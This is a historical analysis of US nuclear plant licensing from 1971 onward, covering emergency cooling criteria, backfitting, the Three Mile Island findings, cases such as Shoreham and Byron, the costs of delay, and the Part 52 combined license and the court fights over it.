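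With more than fifty applications waiting and some utilities short of generating capacity, the AEC issued interim criteria in June 1971, before its task force had finished work. The criteria took effect at once. In a loss-of-coolant accident, the calculated cladding temperature could not exceed 2,300°F (1,260°C), and no more than 1 percent of the cladding could react with water or steam. The emergency cooling system also had to cool the cladding before it became brittle. Some plants had to run at lower power to comply. The estimated reductions were 7 or 8 percent at two reactors in Florida and 2 percent at the new Indian Point unit.

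The AEC explained that research had produced a great deal of information "not available at the time of earlier reviews" (quoted in Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). That is a fair argument for deferral, since a standard fixed in 1966 would have rested on weaker data. The timing of the interim criteria is harder to defend. Walker concludes that the AEC issued them so quickly mainly for political reasons, to reassure the public and its own licensing boards and to avoid delays.

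It failed to do either. In December 1971, five years after the advisory committee had endorsed construction of the new Indian Point reactor, the board considering its license said it did not have enough information to grant one. By then the AEC had announced a single hearing to settle the standard for all plants. Ford and Kendall (1974), who wrote from the critics' side, list the participants as the AEC's staff, the four US reactor manufacturers, a group of eighteen utilities and an alliance of sixty citizens' groups, whose technical arm was the UCS. The hearing ran from January 1972 to July 1973. In December 1973 the AEC announced its final criteria, which lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F.

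Meanwhile, the AEC kept licensing plants. The Pilgrim board refused to hear challenges to the interim criteria because the general hearing would cover them, and the AEC issued the plant's operating license in September 1972. In 1973 Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth sued over twenty plants licensed under the interim criteria, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973).

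The UCS also went to court over Pilgrim and lost. McGowan wrote that if the AEC could not move such challenges into one proceeding, objectors could impose a moratorium on licensing. He added that scientists were rarely unanimous, so a court that demanded unanimity would leave the AEC with no discretion. The final criteria had taken effect in January 1974, and plants had six months to show that they complied.

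McGowan was probably right that it was better to decide a technical standard in one hearing than in dozens. But Pilgrim had permission to run at full power while the AEC was still deciding what adequate emergency cooling was. Under section 50.35, such questions were supposed to be settled by the time a plant was complete, but the AEC didn't settle this one until many of the plants were running.

The second review still had some force, since the AEC made utilities reduce power and improve their cooling systems. But it was unlikely to lead to a plant that could withstand a melted core, which the advisory committee had also wanted in 1966. The AEC's research division had ignored calls from both the committee and the regulatory staff to study such designs, and by 1971 the containment buildings of the first large plants were already standing.

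### Changes to plants already approved

The cooling criteria were a large example of backfitting, which means imposing new safety requirements on a plant already approved or built. Owners of reactors licensed before 1968 had until July 1974 to make improvements. A 1970 rule let the AEC order a backfit if it would give substantial additional protection that public health and safety required.

Designs also changed during construction for more ordinary reasons. Engineers were still working out details that the permit had left open, and regulators were learning from research and operating plants. Individual reviewers also had wide discretion, and the GAO found that they could in effect create a new requirement while reviewing a single application.

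The NRC had set up a committee in 1974 to check that the benefit of each new requirement justified its cost. Staats found that reviewers often imposed a requirement well before the committee considered it, sometimes a couple of years before. The committee could then conclude that the cost was insignificant because companies were already complying. Of the 37 new or revised guides the GAO examined, only eight came with an estimate of the money or time needed to follow them.

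Late changes were expensive. Marcus Rowden, who had chaired the NRC in 1976 and 1977 before joining a law firm, gave the agency's estimates in *Licensing of Nuclear Power Plants*, an article of early 1978. By those estimates, delay cost more than $9 million a month before construction and between $8.5 million and $13 million a month for a finished plant waiting to start. He thought the final hearing therefore came when a plant's owner was least willing to change anything and its opponents had most to gain from delay. GAO's *Reducing Nuclear Powerplant Leadtimes* (1977) listed growing state and local requirements, as well as changing safety criteria, among the reasons that plants took ten years to build.

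After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, investigators made nearly the opposite complaint. The Kemeny Commission, which President Jimmy Carter appointed and Dartmouth president John Kemeny led, found that the NRC usually had no systematic way of deciding which older plants should meet a new safety guideline. In 1975, for example, the NRC introduced a standard plan for reviewing applications but did not apply it to plants that already had construction permits, including TMI-2, the reactor damaged in the accident.

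An NRC official told the investigators that a plant-by-plant review would probably have led the agency to require more than one kind of signal for sealing the containment building. At TMI-2 the building sealed automatically only when the pressure inside rose high enough, several hours into the accident. The delay made little difference to the small amount of radioactive material that escaped.

Industry opposition also mattered. In 1975 the NRC was considering requiring extra instruments to help operators diagnose an accident. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, objected partly because the instruments would cover accidents more severe than plants had to be designed for. The requirement was still not in place in 1979, when the lack of a full temperature display added to the confusion in the TMI-2 control room.

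The two complaints could both be true. If new requirements depended on the reviewer and on a plant's stage of construction, the NRC could require changes of doubtful value from one company and fail to require a useful change from another.

### What NRC reviewers thought

For its 1978 review, the GAO sent questionnaires to 197 technical reviewers who did the NRC's safety reviews, and 169 replied. Sixty-five percent said the NRC was failing, to some degree, to review matters important to safety. Most of them thought the gap was minor, and only 12 people saw it as large or very large. Sixteen said deadlines kept them from reviewing important safety matters, and 12 of them worked in just three branches. Yet 97 percent said designs in their own area were adequate or more cautious than necessary.

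GAO staff spoke with 33 of the reviewers who had reported gaps and given their names. About half said that their concern was minor or that the NRC had since dealt with it. Four wanted the NRC to give higher priority to "generic" issues, its term for safety problems that affected more than one plant, but saw no immediate danger.

This is modest evidence that the NRC was deferring too much. The survey did not cover which problems the agency had postponed from one step to the next, and the GAO did not check any technical decisions itself. The reassuring answers are also limited evidence, because the reviewers were judging a system they ran, and the GAO could follow up only with those willing to be identified.

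The GAO reported that about 60 percent of the reviewers said more than 40 percent of the work for an operating license repeated work from the construction permit. It also found that many conclusions in the NRC's published safety evaluations simply repeated the applicant's data without explaining how the staff had checked them, so the written record did not always show what the second review had added.

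Staats recommended that reviewers record their steps and analyses. The NRC rejected this proposal because it would "produce a mountain of paper for every reactor review," but agreed with most of the GAO's others, including more training.

### Generic issues and Three Mile Island

The accident at TMI-2 happened eleven months after the GAO published its findings. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators cut it back, not realizing for more than two hours that the reactor was losing coolant. The long dispute over emergency cooling had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe and on whether the equipment would work, rather than on small leaks like this one or on operators turning the equipment down.

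In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also interrupted emergency cooling. An NRC inspector spent months trying to get the agency to take the matter seriously, and reached two of its commissioners only a week before the accident at TMI-2. The warning came from a running plant, so better licensing reviews alone might not have produced it.

The Kemeny Commission found serious faults in licensing. It observed that by the time of the full safety review, a company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, which could make the NRC reluctant to order major changes. Justice Douglas had given a similar warning in the Fermi case. The commission said only that money "may" influence the review, and it did not name a plant where this had happened.

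Once the NRC had labeled a problem a generic issue, it could license an individual plant without solving that problem, and the agency left some unsolved for years. One concerned what would happen if a fairly common disturbance occurred and the control rods then failed to shut the reactor down.

TMI-2 also got its license with a safety issue still open. Two years earlier, in 1976, the advisory committee had recommended further study of various possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before the plant began commercial operation, but NRC staff labeled the matter generic. The study might have drawn attention to the kind of accident that followed, in which several things went wrong together. But the NRC normally required companies to analyze only single failures, and nobody can know whether a broader study would have included a stuck valve and confused operators.

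The NRC also commonly issued licenses with open safety items specific to a plant. Responsibility for the plant was supposed to pass from the licensing division to the division that supervised operating reactors. If too many items were open, the operating division could refuse to accept the plant, and neither division then gave it enough attention. TMI-2 was in this position when the accident happened, 13 months after it received its license.

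### Proposals to decide earlier

In its *Commission Recommendations*, the Kemeny Commission called for the NRC to resolve safety issues "before major financial commitments in construction can occur." It proposed several changes:

- The regulator should assign each issue to one stage of licensing where possible, and settle issues that kept recurring by general rule.
- It should be able to hold one hearing for both the construction permit and the operating license whenever the plans were complete enough.
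- Generic issues, and any specific issue left open in a licensing case, should have deadlines.
- The regulator should systematically review operating plants to decide whether new requirements should apply to them, and impose interim safeguards where necessary.
- Hearing boards should pursue any safety issue, even if no party had raised it.

The Kemeny Commission's proposals were meant to shorten the time between licensing a plant and settling a safety question, which could be years. The commission did not object to settling such questions by general rule, as the AEC had done for emergency cooling. Its proposals would have helped less with problems that nobody had noticed, because a deadline can be set only for a known issue.

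Before the accident, people close to the industry had been asking for earlier decisions, mainly to make licensing faster and more predictable. Rowden wanted the NRC to give binding approval to standard designs and to sites before a company applied to build a particular plant. This would greatly reduce the role of the operating license hearing, which he called "anomalous" because it took place after the company had built a billion-dollar plant. The Carter administration had sent Congress a bill along these lines in 1978, but the GAO doubted that it would save much more time than the NRC could save under its existing powers.

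Both reforms depended on a finished design. The Kemeny Commission would have allowed a single hearing only when the plans were "sufficiently complete at the construction permit stage," and Rowden was thinking of standard reactors that companies could build repeatedly. A company that wanted to start building a new kind of reactor before finishing the design would still have needed two approvals.

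## Whether regulators could refuse a finished plant, 1980–1989

In the Fermi case, Justice Douglas had predicted that officials would find it hard to refuse a license once a company had spent millions on a reactor. The 1980s were a good test of this because companies were finishing dozens of large plants, some costing billions of dollars, and the accident at Three Mile Island had made the NRC stricter and the public more suspicious.

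### The record of refusals

In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings*, a 1982 guide for people who wanted to oppose a plant, Hansell warned that the NRC "has never denied a power plant license to an applicant." In January 1984 a licensing board denied a license for the Byron plant in Illinois, but it reversed itself nine months later. In March 2013 the commissioners upheld the denial of a combined license for a third reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. A press release from opponents, carried by Common Dreams (2013), called this the first time they had upheld such a denial for a commercial reactor.

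Calvert Cliffs was very different from the case Douglas had in mind. The applicant was wholly owned by the French utility Électricité de France, as Utility Dive reported, and US law bars foreign control of a reactor. Construction had not started, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* lists the application as still under review when the company gave up in 2015. In 2022 the NRC also rejected an application for an unbuilt reactor from Oklo, a developer of small reactors, because information was missing. The NRC has never finally refused to license a finished power reactor.

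The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commercial Nuclear Power Plant Licensing History 1955–2024* reports 177 construction permits. Its yearly figures for full-power operating licenses add up to 133, including 47 from the 1980s. Regulators usually issued a license for low-power tests first. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Generating Units, 1955-2011* counts 132 of these licenses and 132 full-power licenses, so once regulators had let a reactor start testing, they eventually let it run at full power.

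The NRC lists 40 reactors that their owners canceled while holding a construction permit, 32 of them in the 1980s. Some of these projects had barely begun. The agency's tables do not show how many of the owners had applied for an operating license, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of withdrawal or refusal.

The lack of refusals fits Douglas's prediction but is weak evidence for it. When NRC staff found a problem, they normally asked the company to fix it and kept the application open. The company could keep making repairs until it satisfied the agency or ran out of money, so even an impartial regulator would seldom have had to formally refuse a license. The NRC's response to serious problems at expensive plants is a better test of his prediction.

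### Design and construction errors: Diablo Canyon, Zimmer and Byron

Pacific Gas and Electric built the two Diablo Canyon reactors on the California coast, near the offshore Hosgri fault. Tests revealed the fault too late for it to be considered for the construction permits, according to *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction*, a Congressional Budget Office paper (Ehrlich, 1979). By early 1979 the first reactor was nearly complete but stood idle while the NRC reviewed the earthquake risk again. The company strengthened the plant, and in September 1981 the NRC issued a license for fuel loading and low-power tests. By then the company had spent about $2.3 billion.

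Within days, one of the company's own engineers found a mistake in the earthquake design. The two reactors were mirror images of each other, and engineers had used the wrong diagram to design some of the pipe and equipment supports for the first one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspended the license in November 1981, before the company had loaded any fuel, and required an independent check of the design. The check found more errors, which took years to correct. The NRC allowed low-power tests in April 1984 and issued a full-power license that November. The two reactors cost more than $5 billion.

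The NRC had spent years on the earthquake question and still missed the error, much as the AEC's second review had missed the loose plate at Fermi. But it did take back a finished plant's license. This was easier than refusing a license outright because everyone agreed that the company had made a mistake and could fix it.

Zimmer, on the Ohio River near Cincinnati, was about 97 percent complete when the NRC stopped safety-related construction in November 1982. Its owners, led by Cincinnati Gas & Electric, had spent about $1.7 billion. Workers and a private investigator had reported bad welds, missing records and harassment of quality inspectors. The NRC had fined the company $200,000 a year earlier, but by November it was no longer confident that anyone could show the plant matched its design. The owners then learned that finishing the plant might bring the total cost to more than $3 billion.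 In January 1984 they abandoned the nuclear project, and the plant opened in 1991 as a coal-fired power station.

The NRC never ruled on Zimmer's license, so the plant does not count as a refusal. But the order to stop work had nearly the same effect, because the owners had to pay to prove that the plant was sound. Consumers Power also abandoned its Midland nuclear plant in Michigan in 1984, after buildings had settled in badly compacted soil. By then it had spent about $4 billion, and the plant was about 85 percent complete.

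The Byron plant came closest to a formal refusal. Commonwealth Edison expected its two reactors to cost more than $3 billion, and the first was nearly ready to run. *Review of ALAB-793 (In the Matter of Commonwealth Edison Company)* (Fitzgerald, 1985) includes the NRC appeal board's history of the case. In early 1982 an NRC team found no serious construction defects, but found that contractors had not properly tested and certified some of the inspectors who checked their work. Because those inspectors might have missed defects, the company began to recheck a sample of the work they had approved.

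The licensing board denied the license on January 13, 1984, without waiting for the final results. It had ruled for the company on seven of the eight contested issues, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff filing (1984). On the eighth, quality assurance, it could not be sure that inspectors working for the electrical and piping contractors had been competent. The League of Women Voters of Rockford, one of the groups opposing the license, said in a statement included in a commission hearing transcript that its lawyer had exposed serious deficiencies that nobody would otherwise have litigated.

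The appeal board agreed that the evidence had not justified a license, but it said the licensing board should have waited for the rest of the evidence, and ordered another hearing. By then, properly certified inspectors had rechecked the work that each sampled inspector had approved in his first 90 days. An inspector passed if the certified inspectors agreed with at least 95 percent of his decisions on objective matters, such as dimensions, and 90 percent of his visual judgments of welds. At the three contractors the hearing covered, every sampled inspector met the standard for objective matters, but five failed the one for welds. The plant's engineering firm, Sargent & Lundy, analyzed the defects found and concluded that none affected safety. The licensing board authorized the license in October, and the appeal board upheld it in December.

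The licensing board had been willing to refuse a very expensive plant even though it knew of no dangerous defect. It reversed itself because of new evidence, which a second review is supposed to produce. But that evidence was not fully independent, because the company had run the rechecking program and the plant's own designers had judged the defects.

Congress asked the NRC to study why quality had failed at several construction projects. Three Mile Island Alert's *NUREG-1055 1984 Report to Congress on Quality Assurance* summarizes the agency's response, which recommended, among other things, more team inspections and a tougher review of whether new applicants were capable of building a nuclear plant. Regulators could have asked about a company's competence before construction, when little money had been spent on the plant.

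### Emergency planning: Shoreham and Seabrook

In 1980, after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC adopted a rule that a new plant could not run above 5 percent of full power without an adequate plan to protect people within about 10 miles. State and local governments would normally carry out such a plan. The Shoreham plant on Long Island and the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire had received their construction permits in 1973 and 1976. With construction already under way, the rule reopened the question of whether their sites were suitable.

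In 1983 Suffolk County decided that no evacuation plan could get people safely away from the Shoreham plant, because so few roads led off Long Island, and it refused to take part in emergency planning. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, supported the county. The Long Island Lighting Company finished the plant anyway and received a license for low-power tests in July 1985. At Seabrook, the 10-mile emergency planning zone included six towns in Massachusetts. The first reactor was complete in 1986, but in September of that year Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit emergency plans for the towns, citing the accident at Chernobyl.

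In 1987 the NRC changed its rule on emergency planning. If a state or local government would not cooperate, the agency could now consider a plan written by the utility and assume that officials would do their best in a real emergency. A federal appeals court upheld the change in 1988. The NRC gave full-power licenses to Shoreham in April 1989 and to Seabrook's first reactor in March 1990.

Shoreham's owner never used the license. The plant had cost about $5.5 billion, and two months before the NRC granted the license, the company had agreed to hand the plant to the state for $1 in return for financial help, including higher electricity rates. The state then dismantled it. Seabrook opened at a cost of about $6.5 billion, but its main owner, Public Service Company of New Hampshire, had gone bankrupt in January 1988. The owners canceled Seabrook's second reactor.

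The 1987 rule is the best evidence for Douglas's prediction. Two finished plants could not meet a safety requirement, and the NRC relaxed the requirement. The change was reasonable to defend, because the old rule let a governor block a plant by declining to write an emergency plan, even though Congress had given decisions about radiation safety to the federal government. The NRC might have made the same change if the plants had been cheap, but it had little reason to hurry until two very expensive reactors were sitting idle.

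### How far the investment protected a plant

Douglas was wrong if he meant that the NRC would not impose heavy losses on a company. It halted work at Zimmer and suspended the Diablo Canyon license, and both decisions cost the companies heavily. But each company could still get a license if it could afford the repairs. The NRC never had to tell an owner that a finished plant had a flaw nobody could fix. Shoreham and Seabrook might have forced it to, because the problem was where the plants stood, but the NRC changed the rule that was blocking their licenses.

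Ehrlich identified a more direct way for spending to affect licensing. Under environmental law, the NRC had to compare a plant's costs and benefits with those of the alternatives. It counted only the cost of completing the plant, so every dollar already spent made the plant look better. Economists would generally defend this method, since the money is gone whatever the agency decides. But the method means a late decision favors finishing the plant even when the regulator is unbiased. The NRC still had to ignore the investment when making its separate safety finding.

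Lochbaum (2014) points out in *Nuclear Licensing* that a company had to win at both steps to run its reactor, so opponents could stop it by winning at either one. Opponents never won a lasting refusal at the second step. Their real power, and the NRC's, came from delay, which was expensive because a company with a finished plant was paying interest on nearly all the money it would ever spend on it.

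### What a month of delay cost

Ehrlich estimated that each month of delay cost $8.9 million if it came while the NRC was reviewing the construction permit and $10.6 million if it came during construction. The estimates have three parts:

| Cost of one month's delay, in millions of dollars | Before the permit | During construction |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement electricity, mostly from oil | 2.5 | 2.5 |
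| Inflation in the cost of work still to be done | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Interest on money already spent | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| Total | 8.9 | 10.6 |

Ehrlich did not state a price year. The figures are for an 1,100-megawatt reactor planned in 1976 to open in 1987. They assume 7 percent annual inflation and 9 percent interest, so they are not comparable with costs stated in a single year's prices.

At these rates, an 18-month delay would cost about $160 million before the permit and about $191 million during construction. Ehrlich calculated that saving 18 months in licensing would cut a plant's capital cost by 9 percent and the cost of its electricity by about 7 percent.

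Without inflation, the 18-month delay would cost about $50 million before the permit and $142 million during construction. The gap is much smaller in the totals above because they include inflation, which makes up most of the cost of an early delay. Ehrlich noted that inflation need not be a real loss, because customers would later pay for the electricity in inflated dollars too. Leaving it out somewhat exaggerates the difference, since a 9 percent interest rate also reflects expected inflation.

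Even the higher monthly figure is an average over the whole construction period. By Ehrlich's method, a finished plant that had cost $1.3 billion would lose about $12.4 million a month, including $9.9 million in interest at 9 percent. At that rate, interest on a plant as expensive as Shoreham would be about $41 million a month. Utilities were paying much more than 9 percent on new bonds in the early 1980s.

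### Why construction took so much longer

US reactors that entered service before 1975 took an average of 5.4 years to build, from breaking ground to first producing electricity. Those that entered service from 1985 to 1989 took an average of 12.2 years. These figures come from *Nuclear Power* (1992), a study by the National Research Council, an advisory body unconnected with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

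People in the industry often blamed licensing. In 1982 an Energy Department task force complained that hearing boards accepted vague objections and allowed too much cross-examination, and that NRC staff encouraged opponents by helping them frame their arguments. A House committee had instead blamed the difficulty of managing such complicated projects, trouble raising money and "plain old mistakes by utility management" the year before. Hansell, who quotes both, sides with the committee.

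Ehrlich's paper has the most detailed count of the delays. For 24 projects that received construction permits in the mid-1970s, the NRC's review took 10 months longer on average than its 21-month target. Most of the extra time went to real questions about safety and the environment, such as emergency cooling and earthquake faults. Disputes with the public added about six months on average, but the two kinds of delay overlapped.

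Construction delays were longer and had little to do with the NRC. As of August 1977, 84 reactors under construction were an average of 26 months behind their owners' original schedules:

- Lower forecasts of electricity demand accounted for 27 percent of the delay.
- Trouble raising money accounted for 19 percent.
- Problems managing the project accounted for 18 percent.
- Government decisions of all kinds accounted for 19 percent, and many of these came from courts and state referendums. The NRC's share was no more than about two months per reactor.

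In 1974 the industry expected peak electricity demand to grow by 7.6 percent a year over the next decade, but it grew by only 2.9 percent a year. Utilities therefore had good reason to build slowly, whatever the NRC did.

Ehrlich's count probably understates the effect of regulation. He measured delay against each company's own schedule, so he left out any time the schedule already allowed for the NRC. The count could also miss regulatory delay when a project was late for another reason. Duke Power postponed its Catawba reactors for lack of money, but the NRC's review of their emergency cooling would have held them up anyway. The reactors were on average only 27 percent complete, so most had yet to face the operating license review.

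The count also predates Three Mile Island. The NRC issued no operating licenses in 1979 and then required many changes to plants already under construction. The National Research Council attributes about two years of the later US average to regulatory delay after the accident. Average US construction time rose from 5.5 years before 1978 to 11.1 years afterward in its international comparison, which measures from first concrete to grid connection. Two years would be a little over a third of that increase. Over the same period, the average rose only from 5.1 to 5.9 years in France and from 3.9 to 4.7 in Japan. It rose from 5.7 to 12.8 years in Britain, which had its own licensing system and built gas-cooled reactors.

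Nuclear plants became so expensive mainly because the construction work itself cost more, and both new safety rules and poor management could raise that cost. Excluding interest and inflation, the average cost per kilowatt of capacity rose from $817 for plants that opened in the early 1970s to $3,133 for those that opened in 1987 and 1988, in 1988 dollars. Interest and other costs that grow with construction time made up only about a quarter of the real increase in total construction costs. State utility commissions put much of the blame on management, and during the 1980s they refused to let utilities charge customers for $7.1 billion of nuclear construction spending that they judged imprudent.

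The two explanations are hard to separate because construction started early in the design process. Ehrlich wrote that engineers had designed only 30 to 35 percent of a reactor when the NRC reviewed it for a construction permit, and the National Research Council cites an estimate that many later plants were less than 15 percent designed when construction began. With so much undecided, a new rule or a design mistake could easily force builders to tear out finished work.

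The Carter administration's licensing bill, due to return to Congress in 1979, would have let the NRC issue both licenses before construction. Ehrlich expected this to save almost no time. Hearings on operating licenses had rarely delayed a plant unless significant new information emerged, and preparing a fuller application could use up any time saved. Investors had a stronger reason to want the change after plants like Shoreham and Seabrook sat finished but idle for years. The NRC adopted its own version in 1989.

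## The combined license and its test at Vogtle and Summer, 1989–2024

The NRC published Part 52 on April 18, 1989, after more than a decade of asking Congress for licensing reform that never passed. By then the commissioners believed the 1954 Act already allowed much of what they wanted. In the Federal Register, they attributed many of the old delays to companies' habit of starting construction before finishing their designs. Judge David Sentelle, who later upheld the rule in the D.C. Circuit's *Nuclear Information Resource Service v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), wrote that the NRC had matched the companies' "design-as-you-go" approach with a "regulate-as-you-go" approach.

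The NRC wanted companies to build standard designs repeatedly, so that lessons from one plant would apply to the next. It also wanted to settle licensing questions before construction. It considered standardization the more important aim, because it expected standard designs to make plants safer. Part 50 stayed in force for companies that preferred two-step licensing.

### From the site to the fuel

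Part 52 begins with two optional approvals. An early site permit settles most questions about a site for 10 to 20 years. A design certification approves a standard reactor design. The NRC issues it as a regulation, after public comment and an opportunity for a hearing. Under the 1989 rule, a certification lasted 15 years, and any number of later applicants could use the design without defending it again.

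The company then applies for the combined license. The NRC reviews the final design and holds a public hearing before it issues the license. If the application relies on a certified design and an approved site, the NRC's review of those two subjects covers only whether the design fits the site.

The license sets conditions for operation called inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC). Each ITAAC specifies what to check, how to check it and what result counts as a pass. The NRC makes its safety finding in two steps. Before issuing the license, it must find that meeting all the criteria would give reasonable assurance that the company has built the plant properly and will run it within the law. After construction, it only has to find that the plant meets them. This works only if the list is complete, so the U.S. Code requires criteria that are "necessary and sufficient"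 for that assurance.

ITAAC 801 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, for example, requires an inspection of the installed electrical cables to check the distance between those that serve separate safety systems. These cables must stay physically apart so that a fire or fault in one does not also disable its backup. In June 2022, NRC inspectors found that the company had not kept a required one-inch separation at four valves.

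The company notifies the NRC as it completes each ITAAC. NRC staff review every notice and inspect a sample of the work. When all the ITAAC are complete, the NRC makes the finding required by section 52.103(g) of its regulations, and the company can load fuel.

The table compares when the NRC settles each main question under the two processes.

| Question | Two-step process | Combined license |
|---|---|---|
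| Is the site suitable? | Construction permit | Early site permit or combined license |
| Is the final design safe? | Operating license | Design certification or combined license |
| Is there an adequate emergency plan? | Mostly at the operating license | Mostly at the combined license |
| Does the plant match its approved design? | Operating license | Finding on the ITAAC, after construction |
| Does the reactor behave as predicted with fuel in it? | Startup tests, after the license | Startup tests, after the finding |

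Disputes over emergency planning like those at Shoreham and Seabrook would now mostly come up before construction. In 1987, the National Governors' Association had asked the NRC to approve emergency plans before allowing construction.

The NRC can still order changes to an approved plant if they are necessary for adequate protection of the public.

### Why the design had to be nearly finished

The NRC could promise not to reopen a question only if it had already answered it. The 1989 rule therefore required most applicants for certification to submit an "essentially complete" design, covering everything that could affect safe operation except site-specific parts such as the cooling water intake. The design had to be detailed enough for engineers to write specifications for procurement, construction, and installation. By comparison, a construction permit under Part 50 required only a preliminary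 design.

Some in the industry wanted certification for just the reactor and its main safety systems, leaving the turbines and other supporting equipment for later. The NRC refused in most cases because experience had shown that trouble in the rest of the plant could endanger the reactor. The accident at Three Mile Island, for example, had begun with a failure in the water supply to the steam generators.

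How much testing a design needed depended on how new it was:

- **Improved versions of existing reactors** could rely on the record of plants already running.
- **Passive water-cooled reactors**, which rely more on natural forces such as gravity for emergency cooling, needed some combination of experience, tests and analysis. The NRC did not expect them to need a prototype.
- **Reactors cooled by something other than ordinary water** would probably need a prototype. They used new ways of removing heat and controlling the chain reaction that no licensed US plant had demonstrated.

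The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) agreed that some designs needed prototypes, but argued that a developer that could certify a familiar design without one would have little reason to attempt a safer design that needed one. It wanted the NRC to certify only advanced designs. The NRC replied that existing types were already very safe and that the burden of a prototype was manageable, since several companies could share the cost and the owner could run it commercially afterward. The NRC probably underestimated the problem, because sharing the cost does not help a developer find the first customer for an untested reactor.

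The prototype rule applied to certification, and a company could still apply for a combined license with an uncertified design. The Energy Department had proposed ending that option, but the NRC kept it, partly because every prototype would otherwise have had to go through the full two-step process.

A design was hard to change once the NRC had certified it. Neither the agency nor the designer could amend the certification except to ensure adequate protection or to comply with the rules in force when the NRC issued it. A company building a plant needed an exemption to depart from the certified part of the design. The Nuclear Utility Management and Resources Council (NUMARC), an industry group, warned that builders would need more freedom, given the realities of construction and the small size of the NRC's staff. The NRC thought its rules were flexible enough, and expected certifications to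 leave out some of the detail in the applications.

### The argument over a last hearing

More than 70 individuals and organizations commented on the 1988 draft rule, and they disagreed most about what the public could challenge once a plant was built. The draft would have allowed hearings at that point on whether the plant met its license and on significant new information showing that the site or design had to change to protect the public.

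Several industry commenters said this was the old two-step process under another name. NUMARC wrote that "no one could seriously consider ordering a new plant" with so much uncertainty. The Energy Department wanted no hearing after construction, arguing that federal law does not require one for decisions based only on inspections and tests.

Critics of the industry thought the draft already gave the public too little. The UCS said a licensing proceeding without uncertainty was a sham, and it wanted the last hearing to cover everything material to an operating license. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), an antinuclear group, said the two-step process had cured many problems in existing reactors. Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy said each side would have a 50 percent chance of winning in a perfectly fair proceeding.

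The NRC replied to industry that most of the questions from the old operating license hearing would now come up before construction, so the hearing that remained after construction was much narrower. It told the critics that the public could still contest every question, only earlier, because Part 52 "simply reallocates" uncertainty to the start rather than removing it. In its view, two-step licensing had exposed faults in plants because companies had to finish the design and build to it before operating, which Part 52 also required.

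The NRC also joked about the 50 percent standard. If opponents could contest a design twice, with an even chance each time, they would have a 75 percent chance of stopping the plant, which was unfair by their own definition. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the second hearing as a repeat of the first. Years of construction separate the two, and the opponents' best argument for the second was that new evidence might appear in between.

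The final rule moved toward industry's position. It dropped new information as a ground for a hearing, so the last hearing could cover only whether the plant met its acceptance criteria. Anyone who thought the license itself had become inadequate could petition the commissioners to change it, but had no right to a hearing.

### The court case and the 1992 law

NIRS and others sued. In November 1990 three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the combined license and the early approvals but struck down the limits on the last hearing, as ELR's *Nuclear Info. Resource Serv. v. NRC* (1990) records. The full court reheard the case and upheld all of Part 52 in July 1992, splitting six to four on the hearing limits.

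Sentelle, writing for the majority, found that the Atomic Energy Act required a hearing but did not specify what the hearing had to cover. The Supreme Court had often let agencies settle general questions once, by rule, and rely on the answers in later cases. Under Part 52, opponents could contest every material question at some stage. If new facts undermined an earlier finding, opponents could petition the NRC and ask a court to review a refusal.

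Judge Patricia Wald dissented. The Act required the NRC to find, after construction, that a plant would operate safely, and she thought the right to a hearing had to extend to that finding. She wanted a hearing only for important new safety information that nobody could have raised before. She wrote that the majority's approach rested on an "elephantine assumption" that nothing learned later could cast doubt on a design or site already approved. She also thought a petition was a poor substitute, because the NRC could deny it without a hearing and leave judges with no record to review.

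Wald borrowed a hypothetical example that Eric Glitzenstein, a lawyer for the UCS and NIRS, had given to a Senate committee. The NRC certifies an untried design in 1991. Ten years later a utility proposes to build it near Reno, Nevada, where nobody had any reason to follow the earlier proceeding. Residents cannot contest the design at the license hearing in 2002, because the NRC has already approved it. In 2006, with the plant partly built, new studies raise serious doubts about the design. The residents still cannot get a hearing, because the builder has followed the license.

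Congress settled the legal question within months. The Energy Policy Act of October 24, 1992 wrote the combined license into the Atomic Energy Act and narrowed the last hearing in much the same way as the NRC had. The U.S. Code's *42 USC 2239* sets out the procedure. At least 180 days before the planned fuel loading, the NRC publishes a notice, and anyone whose interests the plant may affect has 60 days to ask for a hearing. The request must make an initial case for two things:

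1. The plant has not met, or will not meet, at least one acceptance criterion in its license.
2. This failure would have specific consequences for operation that are contrary to reasonable assurance of adequate protection.

Even after granting the hearing, the NRC must let the plant run in the meantime if it finds that this would be safe enough. It must also try to decide the dispute by the planned fuel-loading date or within 180 days of the notice, whichever is later.

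This is a hard test for an outsider. A resident would have to identify a particular fault in an unopened plant and explain how it could cause harm. The NRC publishes notices during construction as companies complete ITAAC, but the most useful evidence is likely to come from workers or inspectors. Someone with new evidence against the design itself can still only file a petition. eCFR's *Operation under a combined license* requires the NRC to decide, before the activity in question begins, whether the petition calls for immediate action. Even if the NRC grants the petition, fuel loading can go ahead unless the NRC makes its order effective immediately. Glitzenstein's residents of Reno would be in the same position today.

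ITAAC are good at detecting departures from a plant's approved design, but a plant could pass all of them despite a mistake in the design itself, unless a test happened to expose the mistake.

### Two projects with one design

No one used the combined license for two decades. The NRC certified three designs in the 1990s, but utilities were not ordering reactors. The NRC's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants* (2007) lists a fourth design, Westinghouse's AP1000, certified in January 2006. The AP1000 was a passive water-cooled reactor, so the 1989 rule did not require Westinghouse to build a prototype. No AP1000 was running anywhere when the first US owners received their licenses.

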